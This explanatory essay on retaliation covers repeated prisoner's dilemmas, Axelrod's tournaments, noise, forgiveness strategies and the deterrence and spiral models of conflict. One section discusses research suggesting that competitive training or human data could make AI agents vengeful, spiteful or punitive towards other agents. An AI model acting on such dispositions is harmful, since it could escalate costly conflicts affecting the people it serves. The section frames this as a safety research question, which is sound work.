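# Retaliation as deterrence and retaliation as a sign of conflict-proneness

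## The two readings of retaliation

Retaliation is harming another party, or withdrawing cooperation from it, in response to its harm or defection. Defection means failing to cooperate when the other side counted on it. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have long studied retaliation, and AI agent researchers have recently begun to, because it can have opposite effects. The prospect of retaliation can deter people, firms and states from breaking their agreements. Retaliation can also prolong a small dispute if each side treats the other's response as a new offence.

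Suppose two countries agree to trade steel free of tariffs. A year later country A puts a 10 per cent tariff on steel from country B, and within a week B puts the same tariff on steel from A. B may be protecting the agreement by showing A that a breach brings no lasting gain, which gives A a reason to return to the terms. Or B's government may be prone to conflict. On this reading, it hit back within days without asking why A had acted, would do the same in a quarrel over fishing rights, and will hit back again if A replies. The date, size and target of B's tariff fit both readings, and so does much of what might happen next. A might back down from a vindictive B because A does not want a fight, or double its tariff against a patient B because A's government takes every defence for an attack.

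### The game behind the definitions

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, starts from trade barriers of this kind and reduces the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation invented around 1950. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will choose. Axelrod's payoffs, in dollars, are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
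|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The four numbers have standard letters. T = 5 is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the "punishment" for mutual defection (the name does not imply that either player is punishing the other), and S = 0 is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod (2000) notes that theorists usually add a second condition, R > (S + T)/2, so that two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, that means 3 > 2.5. In a single game, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, with 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason,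 each gets 1 instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

Players who meet repeatedly can respond to a defection, and two simple strategies do so differently. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If A defects once against B, who plays tit for tat, and then returns to cooperating, A gets 5, then 0 when B retaliates, then 3 a round as before. A's total for the first two rounds is 5, one point less than cooperation would have brought. If B plays grim trigger instead, A never gets 3 again. A's best option after the first defection is to keep defecting for 1 a round, and by the third round A's total is lower than it would have been with continued cooperation.

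In the round right after the breach, though, the two strategies make the same move, so an observer who saw only that round could not tell a player who will forgive at the first chance from one who never will.

Axelrod uses "provocability" to mean readiness to answer an uncalled-for defection with a defection of one's own. In his computer tournaments between strategies, it was one of four properties associated with success, along with avoiding unnecessary conflict, forgiving after responding, and behaving clearly enough for the other player to adapt. This surprised Axelrod, who had started out believing that one should be slow to anger. He came to think that a prompt response is better, because an unanswered defection suggests to the other player that defecting is worthwhile. But he also thought the response should be moderate. If a superpower probes the limits of an arms agreement, the other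 side should respond early, because if it lets the probes accumulate, it may later need a response so large that it causes more trouble.

A threat is credible when the other side expects the threatener to carry it out if they ignore it. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that this expectation comes from commitment, which means deliberately and visibly giving up the freedom to back down. One way to commit is to stake a reputation. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it needs a reputation for carrying out such threats when it deals with later accidents. A lawsuit that costs more than it recovers looks like malice in isolation, but it may be ordinary business over a series of accidents.

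When a credible threat of retaliation works, no retaliation takes place. Axelrod's example is the western front in the First World War, where soldiers in opposing trenches often held their fire as long as the other side did. One soldier wrote in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the road behind the enemy's lines, which was crowded with ration wagons. His side mostly left it alone because the enemy would have responded by stopping his side's rations. Anyone counting acts of retaliation on that road would have found few, and might have concluded that neither side was inclined to retaliate.

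### Dispositions and models of conflict

Other terms describe the agent rather than a single act. Conflict-proneness is a disposition to start, escalate or prolong mutually costly conflict across many situations. Three narrower dispositions come from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to reduce the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering from advanced AI. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the group, defines punitiveness as a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers. Spite is a preference for frustrating the preferences of others, and vengefulness is spite towards those the agent believes have wronged or harmed it. Punitiveness therefore describes how severely an agent punishes, while vengefulness describes its motive. A vengeful agent may be too weak to do much damage, and an agent with no wish to hurt anybody may punish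 far too hard because it miscalculated.

Counter-punishment is punishing someone for having punished. If A doubles its steel tariff because B retaliated, an outsider would call that counter-punishment, but A's government may see it differently. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, points out that an adversary may regard the act we want to deter as retaliation for something we did earlier, and may feel bound to carry it out to keep its own threats believable.

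Political scientists have two models of how such exchanges lead to war. In the deterrence model, conflict arises when an aggressor doubts the other side's will to punish, so firmness prevents conflict and concessions encourage it. In the spiral model, conflict arises when parties who want security read each other's defensive acts as hostile, so firmness makes the conflict worse. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Theories of International Politics and Theories of U.S. Foreign Policy*, a state in a spiral punishes another expecting compliance but meets retaliation, while in the deterrence model a state appeases an aggressor, who then ignores its warnings once appeasement ends. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that the heated dispute between the two camps is less about rival theories than about what particular states intend.

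### Why the question arises for AI agents

The same uncertainty now applies to AI agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that groups of advanced AI agents already do work ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. Agents in these roles will meet other agents that cheat them, and their developers will determine how they respond, either deliberately or by failing to consider it.

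Building an agent that never retaliates does not solve the problem. In its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, because people are unlikely to deploy an exploitable altruist in most real-world settings. Its example is an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas. In the table above, that agent would earn 0 every round against a steady defector, who would earn 5. The foundation wants propensities (what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do) that lead to mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present. It also says that the same propensity can enhance cooperation in one context and lead to conflict in another, and gives punitiveness as an example.

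Taylor starts from the worst case, the deliberate creation of suffering during a conflict between advanced AI systems. She lists properties that would make a system more likely to start or escalate such a conflict, including punitiveness and tendencies to make large threats and to escalate. Yet she writes that punitiveness "must be distinguished from desirable behaviors like norm enforcement or deterrence". She proposes this distinction as a research task but offers no test for it. The two organisations use the word slightly differently, since Taylor's definition includes disproportion and the foundation gives no definition. They agree that a tendency to punish cannot be judged good or bad without examining how it works.

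Taylor also asks under what conditions training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. The payoff table shows how a developer could select for an unforgiving strategy without intending to. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat and grim trigger both earn 0 in the first round and 1 in every round after, so a training score that measured only losses to constant defectors would not distinguish forgiving tit for tat from unforgiving grim trigger. Against a partner who defects once and then tries to make amends, grim trigger scores higher for as long as the partner keeps trying, because it earns 5 a round by defecting against a cooperator.

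Hammond and colleagues describe another route to the same result. They think it plausible that evolution selected for vengefulness, aggression and spite towards out-groups in humans, and that competitive training could select for such traits in machine-learning systems. This might happen where developers pick agents by their performance relative to other agents, so that one agent's loss is another's gain. If a punishment takes 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the target, the punisher still gains 2 points relative to the target, whether or not the target did anything wrong or behaves better afterwards. Tit for tat would do badly in such a contest because, as Axelrod stresses, it succeeds without ever outscoring the player it faces.

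Models may also pick up vengefulness from human-written training data, as they do other human biases. Hammond and colleagues accept that willingness to punish defectors is critical to sustaining cooperation in many contexts, but they call vengefulness "a crude instrument" and would prefer punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary waste. All this is conjecture about what training has done to existing systems. They say it is still largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more conflict-prone than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

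### Deterring, escalating, revealing

Arguments about retaliation often fail to separate whether it deters, whether it escalates conflict, and what it reveals about the agent who retaliates. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily settle the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

According to Myerson, the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability that the threatener punishes if provoked minus the probability that it punishes without provocation. An agent that punishes nine provocations in ten and punishes well-behaved neighbours one time in ten has a difference of 0.8. If the same agent punishes well-behaved neighbours seven times in ten, the difference falls to 0.2, even though it punishes provocations just as often. Deterrence therefore needs believable restraint as much as believable resolve, and a record of fierce retaliation is evidence only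 about resolve. Each act of retaliation also follows a provocation that the threat failed to prevent, so a collection of such acts over-represents deterrence's failures.

Retaliation can escalate the dispute in which it occurs and still deter others. Jervis gives the example of a large chain store that answers a small rival's price cut with a deeper one. The store loses money and intensifies the fight, but it may still come out ahead if other would-be rivals are deterred. A growing conflict also does not show that retaliation made it grow. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, uses "spiral" for any conflict process that feeds on itself. This describes a pattern, while the spiral model is a claim about its cause, and Jervis warns against inferring the cause from the pattern. The United States and Japan exchanged threats and countermeasures through the 1930s until Pearl Harbor, but in his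 view the exchange mostly revealed goals that were incompatible from the start.

Of the three questions, what retaliation reveals about the agent is the hardest to answer from a single case. Taylor attributes a preference to a system only if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike those of its training, the system chooses actions that it believes will bring about a given consequence. By that standard, B's tariff is almost no evidence of B's character. An agent who wants to deter also has a motive to look vengeful, because a real appetite for revenge makes threats believable without extra effort and a good imitation works nearly as well. Myerson grants that a state might want others to think it insensitive to the costs of war, a pose he calls "a kind of rational craziness". Schelling remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate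 man, but he also doubted that an observer could often tell whether someone was using such a tactic by calculation, intuition or accident.

With AI systems, researchers can at least put the same agent through many situations and vary who is watching, what will happen later and whether punishment could change anything. Taylor concedes that researchers cannot yet simulate a high-stakes conflict between powerful systems faithfully enough to confirm that their measurements would predict behaviour in a real one. But they can check whether a measurement taken in one setting predicts behaviour in other settings they can test.

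## Repeated-game theory: why cooperation needs a credible reply to defection

Part of the case for retaliation is purely theoretical. Game theorists can assume players who care only about their own payoffs, with no temper or wish to hurt anyone, and work out when the prospect of retaliation would make them cooperate.

Retaliation would not deter defection in a single prisoner's dilemma, or in a game with a known last round. If both players know that round ten is the last, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect there. Defecting in round nine then puts no later cooperation at risk, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Retaliation can deter these players only if there may always be another round.

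### How much the future must matter

Suppose each round is worth a fraction w of the round before it. Economists call w the discount factor. It is below 1 because people value later payoffs less and because the relationship may end before the next round. One point in every round forever is worth 1 + w + w² + ..., or 1/(1 − w). With w = 0.9 that is 10 points, so mutual cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 30.

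A player who defects against grim trigger gains T − R = 2 points at once, then loses R − P = 2 points in every later round, a loss worth 2w/(1 − w) today. The loss is at least as large as the gain if w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here.

Tit for tat deters permanent defection as well as grim trigger does, since both respond to it with the same moves. It is less effective against a player who defects once and then cooperates. That player gains 2 points now and loses R − S = 3 in the next round, so deterrence requires 3w ≥ 2, or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. If w is a little lower, a player can profit by alternating between defection and cooperation for the whole game. Axelrod proved that, because tit for tat responds only to the last move, a player who cannot gain by always defecting or by alternating cannot gain in any other way.

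The table shows the value of three plans against tit for tat. The last column also gives the value of defecting forever against grim trigger.

| w | Always cooperate | Alternate, defecting first | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 14.0 |

At w = 0.6, grim trigger keeps a selfish partner cooperating, because cooperation earns the partner 7.5 and defection earns 6.5. Tit for tat fails at the same w, because the partner can earn 7.8 by alternating between defection and cooperation. The harsher punishment therefore works on a less patient partner. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, adds that grim trigger can sustain cooperation in worse conditions than any other strategy. This is the best theoretical case for never forgiving, but it assumes that the partner knows in advance what a defection will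 trigger and that nobody defects by mistake.

The discount factor can change during a relationship. Axelrod notes that when a manufacturer starts to fail, even its best customers find faults in the goods and refuse to pay, because they no longer expect to need it. Retaliation can also lower the discount factor. Axelrod warns against trying to drive a rival power into bankruptcy, since a rival that sees no future in the relationship has little reason to hold back and may escalate while it still can.

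Axelrod also proved a more general result about "nice" strategies, his name for those that never defect first. If everyone in a population uses the same nice strategy, a newcomer can do better than the rest by defecting once, unless that strategy has some chance of responding to the first defection. In theory the response can come late and need not be certain, as long as it is likely enough to make the defection unprofitable.

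These results concern cooperation that already exists. A population that always defects is also stable, whatever the value of w, because a lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with. But a small group of tit-for-tat players can invade it. With w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player scores 30 against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against a constant defector, while defectors score 10 against each other. Tit for tat therefore averages a higher score than the defectors once about 5 per cent of its games are with its own kind.

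### Axelrod's tournaments

The thresholds show what a known threat can do, but players seldom know each other's strategies. To see which strategies work when players have to learn about each other by playing, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen entries and added a program that chose at random. Each program played a 200-round game against every other program and against a copy of itself, and he ran the tournament five times. Two players who always cooperated would each score 600 points a game, and two who always defected would each score 200. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, and the best of the others averaged 401.

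Before a second tournament, Axelrod sent the entrants his analysis of the first, including the finding that tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won it. He received 62 entries from six countries. Each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end. The games averaged 151 rounds, which made constant cooperation worth 453 points. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again and won again.

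Some entrants had concluded from the first tournament that it pays to be forgiving. Others had concluded that it pays to exploit people who think so. One program of the second kind, TESTER, defected in the first round. If the other player ever retaliated, TESTER cooperated by way of apology and played tit for tat from then on. If not, it cooperated twice and then defected in every other round. Another, TRANQUILIZER, cooperated for a dozen or two dozen rounds before trying an unprovoked defection, and defected more often if nothing happened. Axelrod's appendix makes it possible to work out how three nice programs did against them:

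| Program | Average over all games | Against TESTER | Against TRANQUILIZER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 435 | 452 | 446 |
| Tit for two tats | 408 | 227 | 390 |
| Grim trigger | 380 | 158 | 241 |

Tit for two tats never responded to TESTER's defections, because TESTER never defected twice in a row. It therefore alternated between scoring 0 and 3 points for most of the game, and it finished 24th overall. TESTER exploited three versions of a more elaborate program in the same way. These programs estimated how the other player reacted to their moves and calculated that they should keep cooperating with a partner who cooperated just over half the time. If they had defected on the second move, TESTER would have responded by cooperating.

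Grim trigger responded and TESTER apologised, but grim trigger kept defecting and TESTER soon did the same. Grim trigger scored 158 points, barely more than the 151 that two constant defectors would have got. Because of one exploratory defection in the first round, it scored almost 300 points less than tit for tat. It came seventh of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it was the worst of the 39 nice programs. As Axelrod explains, grim trigger had no way to announce its threat, so its partners could detect it only when it was too late to adjust.

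Programs that exploited others did not do well either. TRANQUILIZER came 27th and TESTER 46th. The best of the programs that defected first, HARRINGTON, came eighth. Axelrod then simulated further tournaments in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. HARRINGTON spread for about 200 generations, until the programs it exploited had become rare, and by the thousandth it had died out. Axelrod concludes from such cases that people who always cooperate hurt bystanders as well as themselves, because exploiters who succeed with them will go on to try others. On this view, retaliation partly serves to protect third parties.

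The results may not hold for other sets of entrants. Axelrod reweighted the second tournament in six ways, each time multiplying the influence of one type of opponent by five, and tit for tat won five of the six. But he also proved that no strategy is best against all others when the future matters enough. He reports that in a later simulation by Linster, grim trigger did well among players who kept offering cooperation however often it punished them. Tit for tat's success is therefore good evidence for prompt and forgiving retaliation among opponents who learn from it, but weaker evidence about opponents who do not.

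### Noise and the echo

The other assumption behind grim trigger was that nobody makes mistakes. Noise, meaning errors in carrying out or observing a move, causes trouble even for tit for tat, as a game in the first tournament had already shown. One entry, JOSS, played tit for tat except that it defected after about one in ten of its partner's cooperative moves. Against tit for tat, it first did this in round 6. Tit for tat retaliated in round 7, JOSS retaliated in round 8, and they continued to take turns defecting. In round 25 JOSS made another unprovoked defection, and after that both defected in every round. The game ended 241 to 236, less than half of what each could have scored.

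An accidental defection does the same damage. In the next table, A and B both play tit for tat, but A defects by mistake in round 3 and B in round 7 (C is cooperation and D is defection).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D | D |
| B's move | C | C | C | D | C | D | D (error) | D |
| A's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
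| B's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In round 4, A copies B's cooperation from round 3 and B copies A's defection, so they swap moves. They keep swapping every round, and each averages 2.5 points per round. Only another error can stop this echo. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, as B does in round 7, both defect until another error occurs.

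The two kinds of error are equally likely, so in the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average is ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if both players tossed coins. Making errors rarer does not raise the long-run average, because the errors that end an echo become rarer along with the errors that start one. It does help in a short game, which may end before the first mistake. Two grim-trigger players do worse, since their first error ends cooperation for good and their average sinks towards 1.

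Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misperceive any given move. Tit for tat still came first. It got into many long echoes of retaliation, but a second misperception often ended them, and many of the other programs were less forgiving.

Because of the echo, onlookers should be careful about judging character from the length of a dispute. Of the eight defections in rounds 3 to 8 of the table, two were accidents and six copied the other player's last move. A and B used the same strategy as in the two peaceful rounds at the start, and neither became more hostile.

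### Ways of stopping the echo

One repair is to let some defections pass. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives the value of q that Nowak and Sigmund proposed for very patient players:

q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)]

With Axelrod's payoffs this is the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2, so q = 1/3. The two terms correspond to the two ways of deviating from cooperation described earlier. A partner who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 if the player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. Defecting once brings no net gain if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A partner who always defects gets 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average, which exceeds 3 only when q is above 1/2. A player can therefore forgive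 at most one-third of defections before a partner gains by defecting. When partners are less patient, the first limit falls to 1 − 2/(3w), which is 26 per cent at w = 0.9 and zero at w = 2/3.

When two players with q = 1/3 fall into an echo, the player whose turn it is to retaliate has a one-in-three chance in each round of forgiving instead. An accidental defection then leads to two retaliations on average. But constant defectors can exploit this generosity. Against one of them, generous tit for tat earns 2/3 of a point a round, while ordinary tit for tat earns 1.

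Whether strict retaliation is worth its drawbacks depends on the other strategies in the population. Brembs describes a simulation in which Nowak and Sigmund started with 100 strategies in equal numbers, including one close to tit for tat. Strategies that nearly always defected spread first, at the expense of the most forgiving ones. Once their victims had become rare, the near-tit-for-tat players displaced them. A more generous strategy then replaced tit for tat almost completely, and the population did better with less retaliation.

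Another repair tracks which player was in the wrong. Sugden introduced the idea of good standing in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), and Boyd used it in *Mistakes Allow Evolutionary Stability in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1989). Both players start in good standing. A player loses it by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. A player using contrite tit for tat defects only when they are in good standing and the other player is not.

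Suppose that A again defects by mistake in round 3 and so loses good standing. In round 4 B retaliates and keeps its own good standing, because the retaliation is justified. A cooperates in that round, accepts the payoff of 0 and regains good standing. In round 5 both cooperate. B retaliates only once, and constant defectors gain nothing, because they never regain the standing they need for others to cooperate with them.

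This works only if both players agree about what happened. Suppose instead that A cooperated in round 3 but B misread the move as a defection. B retaliates in round 4, believing this is justified. A thinks B has defected for no reason and retaliates in round 5. B thinks the matter is closed, so B takes A's move as a new offence. The echo returns even though both players are following the rules of good standing exactly.

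Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these repairs in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using the programs from the second tournament with random errors in carrying out moves. The generous version did very well among programs not designed for noise. When the other players had adapted to noise, the contrite version did better still, because it restored cooperation quickly without being open to exploitation. Contrition helps with errors in carrying out moves, so the result does not show how the contrite version would do when players misread each other.

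A strategy known as Pavlov, or win-stay-lose-shift, repeats its last move after getting 3 or 5 and changes it after getting 0 or 1. If A and B both play Pavlov and A defects by mistake, A repeats its defection and B switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Pavlov did less well in Wu and Axelrod's mixed field, where it was not robust, but a strategy close to it took over in more than 80 per cent of another set of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, which Brembs also describes.

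Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, give Pavlov stronger theoretical support. They prove that once nearly everyone uses Pavlov, it can repel an invasion of a fixed size by any mixture of other strategies, provided players are very patient and errors very rare. They also prove that no unforgiving strategy, such as grim trigger or constant defection, can do this. The two findings are compatible, since keeping a population is easier than winning in a mixed field. With Axelrod's payoffs, though, someone who defects once against Pavlov gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, so the slightest impatience makes defection the better choice. Dal Bó and Pujals also say that experiments with people have given Pavlov little support.

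When retaliation can vary in size, a similar repair is to return less harm than was received. Axelrod suggests returning only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat. If both sides do this, a first harm of 1 leads to replies of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the total including the first harm approaches 10. The harm returned for each unit received is called the reaction coefficient. If it is exactly 1, the exchange never shrinks, and above 1 it grows. Axelrod also cites Betts's proposal that NATO move one American division for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised. If both sides had reacted at that rate, the total would have stopped at one and a half times the first move. The reply still has to hurt enough to deter, so a low coefficient suits cases where the temptation is small or the victim has other protection.

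### When punishing costs the punisher

The programs in the tournaments retaliated automatically. A player who can reconsider after a defection may find that retaliation is not worth it, and a partner who foresees this will not fear the threat.

Tit for tat has this problem. Suppose w = 0.9, A has just defected against B, and both will play tit for tat from here on. If B retaliates, the echo begins and B gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 26.3 points. If B lets this one defection pass, both cooperate and B gets 30, so B loses 3.7 points by retaliating. A compared the same two sums before defecting, and they are equal at w = 2/3. When w is higher, the prospect of an echo deters A but also gives B a reason not to start one, and when w is lower, B gains by retaliating but A is not deterred. Tit for tat's threat therefore both deters and is worth carrying out only when w is exactly 2/3.

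Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame-perfect if no player could ever gain by departing from their own strategy, including after somebody has defected. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect if w is at least 1/2. Once both players are defecting forever, neither gains by cooperating alone, because that player would get 0 instead of 1. But a player thinking of defecting may still doubt the threat and count on a fresh start, because both players would gain by agreeing to one.

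Contrite tit for tat does better because it gives the punisher a reason to retaliate. A cooperates while B punishes, so B gets 5 points for retaliating, against 3 for letting the defection go. A accepts the punishment as long as w is at least 1/3, since refusing for a round brings 1 point now but delays the return to 3 points a round. Deterring A from defecting in the first place still requires w to be at least 2/3.

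Limited punishment can be credible in other kinds of game too. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which players prepare their actions before a deadline, get chances to revise them at random moments, and are paid only for the actions in place at the end. Earlier work on these games had relied on punishments like grim trigger. Hao and colleagues designed strategies in which players retaliate for a set fraction of the remaining time and then return to the cooperative plan. They showed that these strategies are subgame-perfect as long as the gain from deviating does not exceed the loss from the retaliation. Cooperation fades as the deadline approaches, because less time is left to punish.

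Future gains can make a threat to retaliate credible when the same players keep meeting or when other potential offenders are watching. Schelling's insurance company, for example, sues at a loss to discourage later claims. Future gains don't make the threat credible when a stranger wrongs someone once and nobody else is watching.

### Revenge as a commitment

In an example from Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988), Jones owns a 200-dollar briefcase that Smith would like to steal. If Smith steals it, Jones can go to court to get it back and have Smith jailed, but he would lose 300 dollars in earnings by spending the day there. If he does nothing, he loses only 200 dollars. If Smith expects Jones to choose the smaller loss, he steals the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and Jones loses nothing.

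Jones ends up with more money because he has a motive to retaliate, even though acting on it would lose him money. His anger makes his threat credible, as Schelling's commitments do, but it takes no preparation because he has no wish to back down. Frank thinks anger can also help in repeated dealings. Punishing someone hurts the punisher immediately and benefits him later, so people who give too much weight to the present would often fail to punish even when it would benefit them in the long run. Anger gives them an immediate reason to punish.

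Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari (1992) set out in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games*, to study whether a desire for revenge could survive if it sometimes harms the people who have it. In these models, preferences determine what players do, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Vengefulness therefore spreads only if vengeful people end up materially better off, however much they enjoy revenge.

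To illustrate with Frank's numbers, suppose most owners are calm, and a thief can tell whether an owner is calm or vengeful in a share s of cases. When he cannot tell, he steals, because the owner is probably calm. Calm owners lose 200 dollars every time. Vengeful owners lose nothing when the thief recognises them and 300 dollars when he does not, so their average loss is 300(1 − s) dollars. They do better than calm owners if s is more than 1/3. If thieves can never tell the difference, vengeful owners lose 300 dollars while calm owners lose 200, and vengefulness dies out. If vengeful owners become so common that thieves leave all strangers alone, calm owners get most of the protection without being vengeful themselves.

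Vengefulness therefore makes threats credible only where others can detect it. But the more that calm people fake anger, the less reliable a show of anger is as a sign of vengefulness. Frank answers that some signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, are hard to produce at will. If he is wrong about that, his argument explains much less.

### Why motive and function come apart

If Frank's account is even partly right, we can infer little about why an agent retaliates from the fact that its retaliation deters. Jones deters Smith because he wants revenge, but tit for tat, a strategy with no desires, also deters. Hao and colleagues call their strategies "vengeful" because the threat of retaliation discourages betrayal. This describes the strategies' function, and they need not be vengeful in Taylor's sense, which requires an intrinsic wish to frustrate wrongdoers.

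The mismatch runs the other way too. An owner who hides his vengefulness from thieves has the motive and gets no deterrence from it.

In Frank's account, vengefulness makes a threat credible, but it also makes noise more harmful, because the same strength of feeling keeps a mistaken quarrel going. In the example with w = 0.9, retaliating and starting an echo left B 3.7 points worse off. A calm B would therefore let the defection pass. A B who valued revenge at more than 3.7 points would retaliate, and would want to do so again each time its turn came round, even if A's first defection had been an accident. Whether the deterrence is worth the added conflict depends on how often the agent mistakes an accident for an offence, and on whether anything, such as an apology, can satisfy its desire for revenge.

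Theory suggests looking for the motive in cases where retaliation can no longer benefit the agent, such as the last round of a game of known length or a single encounter that nobody else will hear of. A calculating agent should stop retaliating in these cases, while a vengeful one should continue. But an agent playing tit for tat would also retaliate in the last round, because the rule has no exception for it. Retaliation with no possible benefit is therefore evidence that the agent isn't calculating, but it doesn't show whether the agent wants revenge or is following a habit that benefits it in other situations.

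## Models of deterrence and spirals when intentions are unknown

Unlike the players in the repeated games above, governments seldom know each other's payoffs, so a government deciding whether to retaliate has to guess whether its opponent wants conquest or is merely afraid. On 19 April 2024 Israel struck an air base near the Iranian city of Isfahan, apparently its first military response to an Iranian attack the weekend before. According to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), many of Israel's allies were relieved that the strike was small, because they feared a wider war. Hawkish members of the Israeli cabinet had seen the same attack and response but thought that a small strike would only embolden Iran.

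### Jervis's two models

Jervis set out the theory behind each camp in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Suppose country A is content with things as they are and country B has just done something hostile.

In the deterrence model, B wants more than it admits. When A makes a concession, B concludes that its threats worked and makes a new demand. When A finally threatens war, B thinks A is bluffing, pushes too far and sets off a war.

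In the spiral model, B wants to be safe. A's punishment angers or frightens B, so B arms or becomes more willing to use force. A decides that the punishment was too mild and increases it. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war, even though a concession at the start would have settled their dispute.

| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| What B wants | More than it has asked for | Security |
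| A's mistake | Expecting a concession to satisfy B | Expecting punishment to make B comply |
| B's mistake | Taking A's later threats for bluffs | Taking A's defensive acts for aggression |
| Effect of early firmness | Prevents war | Brings war closer |

Both models can explain what A sees next, which makes it hard for A to tell which one is right. If A retaliates and B becomes more hostile, a believer in the deterrence model will say that B was aggressive all along and needs a stronger response, while a believer in the spiral model will say that the retaliation made B hostile and should stop.

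Governments also tend to misjudge their own part in a quarrel. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's chapter, leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks, believe that the other side forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. When the other side retaliates, the leaders see malice from an opponent that knows it is in the wrong and will back down if challenged.

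Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threats are more dramatic than cooperation. He cites an argument by Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build more weapons. Perle reasoned that the country would need them if the Soviets were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were peaceful. The argument leaves out the possibility that the weapons would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union into becoming dangerous.

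### The security dilemma

This can happen even when no one is foolish. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses "security dilemma" to mean that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states often lack such purely defensive options. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid German coasts and cut off German colonies.

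Jervis analyses the dilemma with a game called the Stag Hunt, in which both players like mutual cooperation best but neither wants to cooperate alone. Suppose a country gets 4 points if both countries stay unarmed, 3 if it alone arms, 2 if both arm and 1 if it alone is unarmed. It should stay unarmed only if it thinks the other country is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If being caught unarmed instead means conquest, worth −5 points, the country has to be at least 87.5 per cent sure that the other will stay unarmed, even though it values peace as much as before.

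A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before responding. A vulnerable country may have to attack at the slightest provocation, because it might not survive to retaliate. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to show its intentions, with Austria, which had strong neighbours and felt it had to interfere in other states' affairs. An observer comparing their conduct might have thought Austria more belligerent, though much of the difference came from geography.

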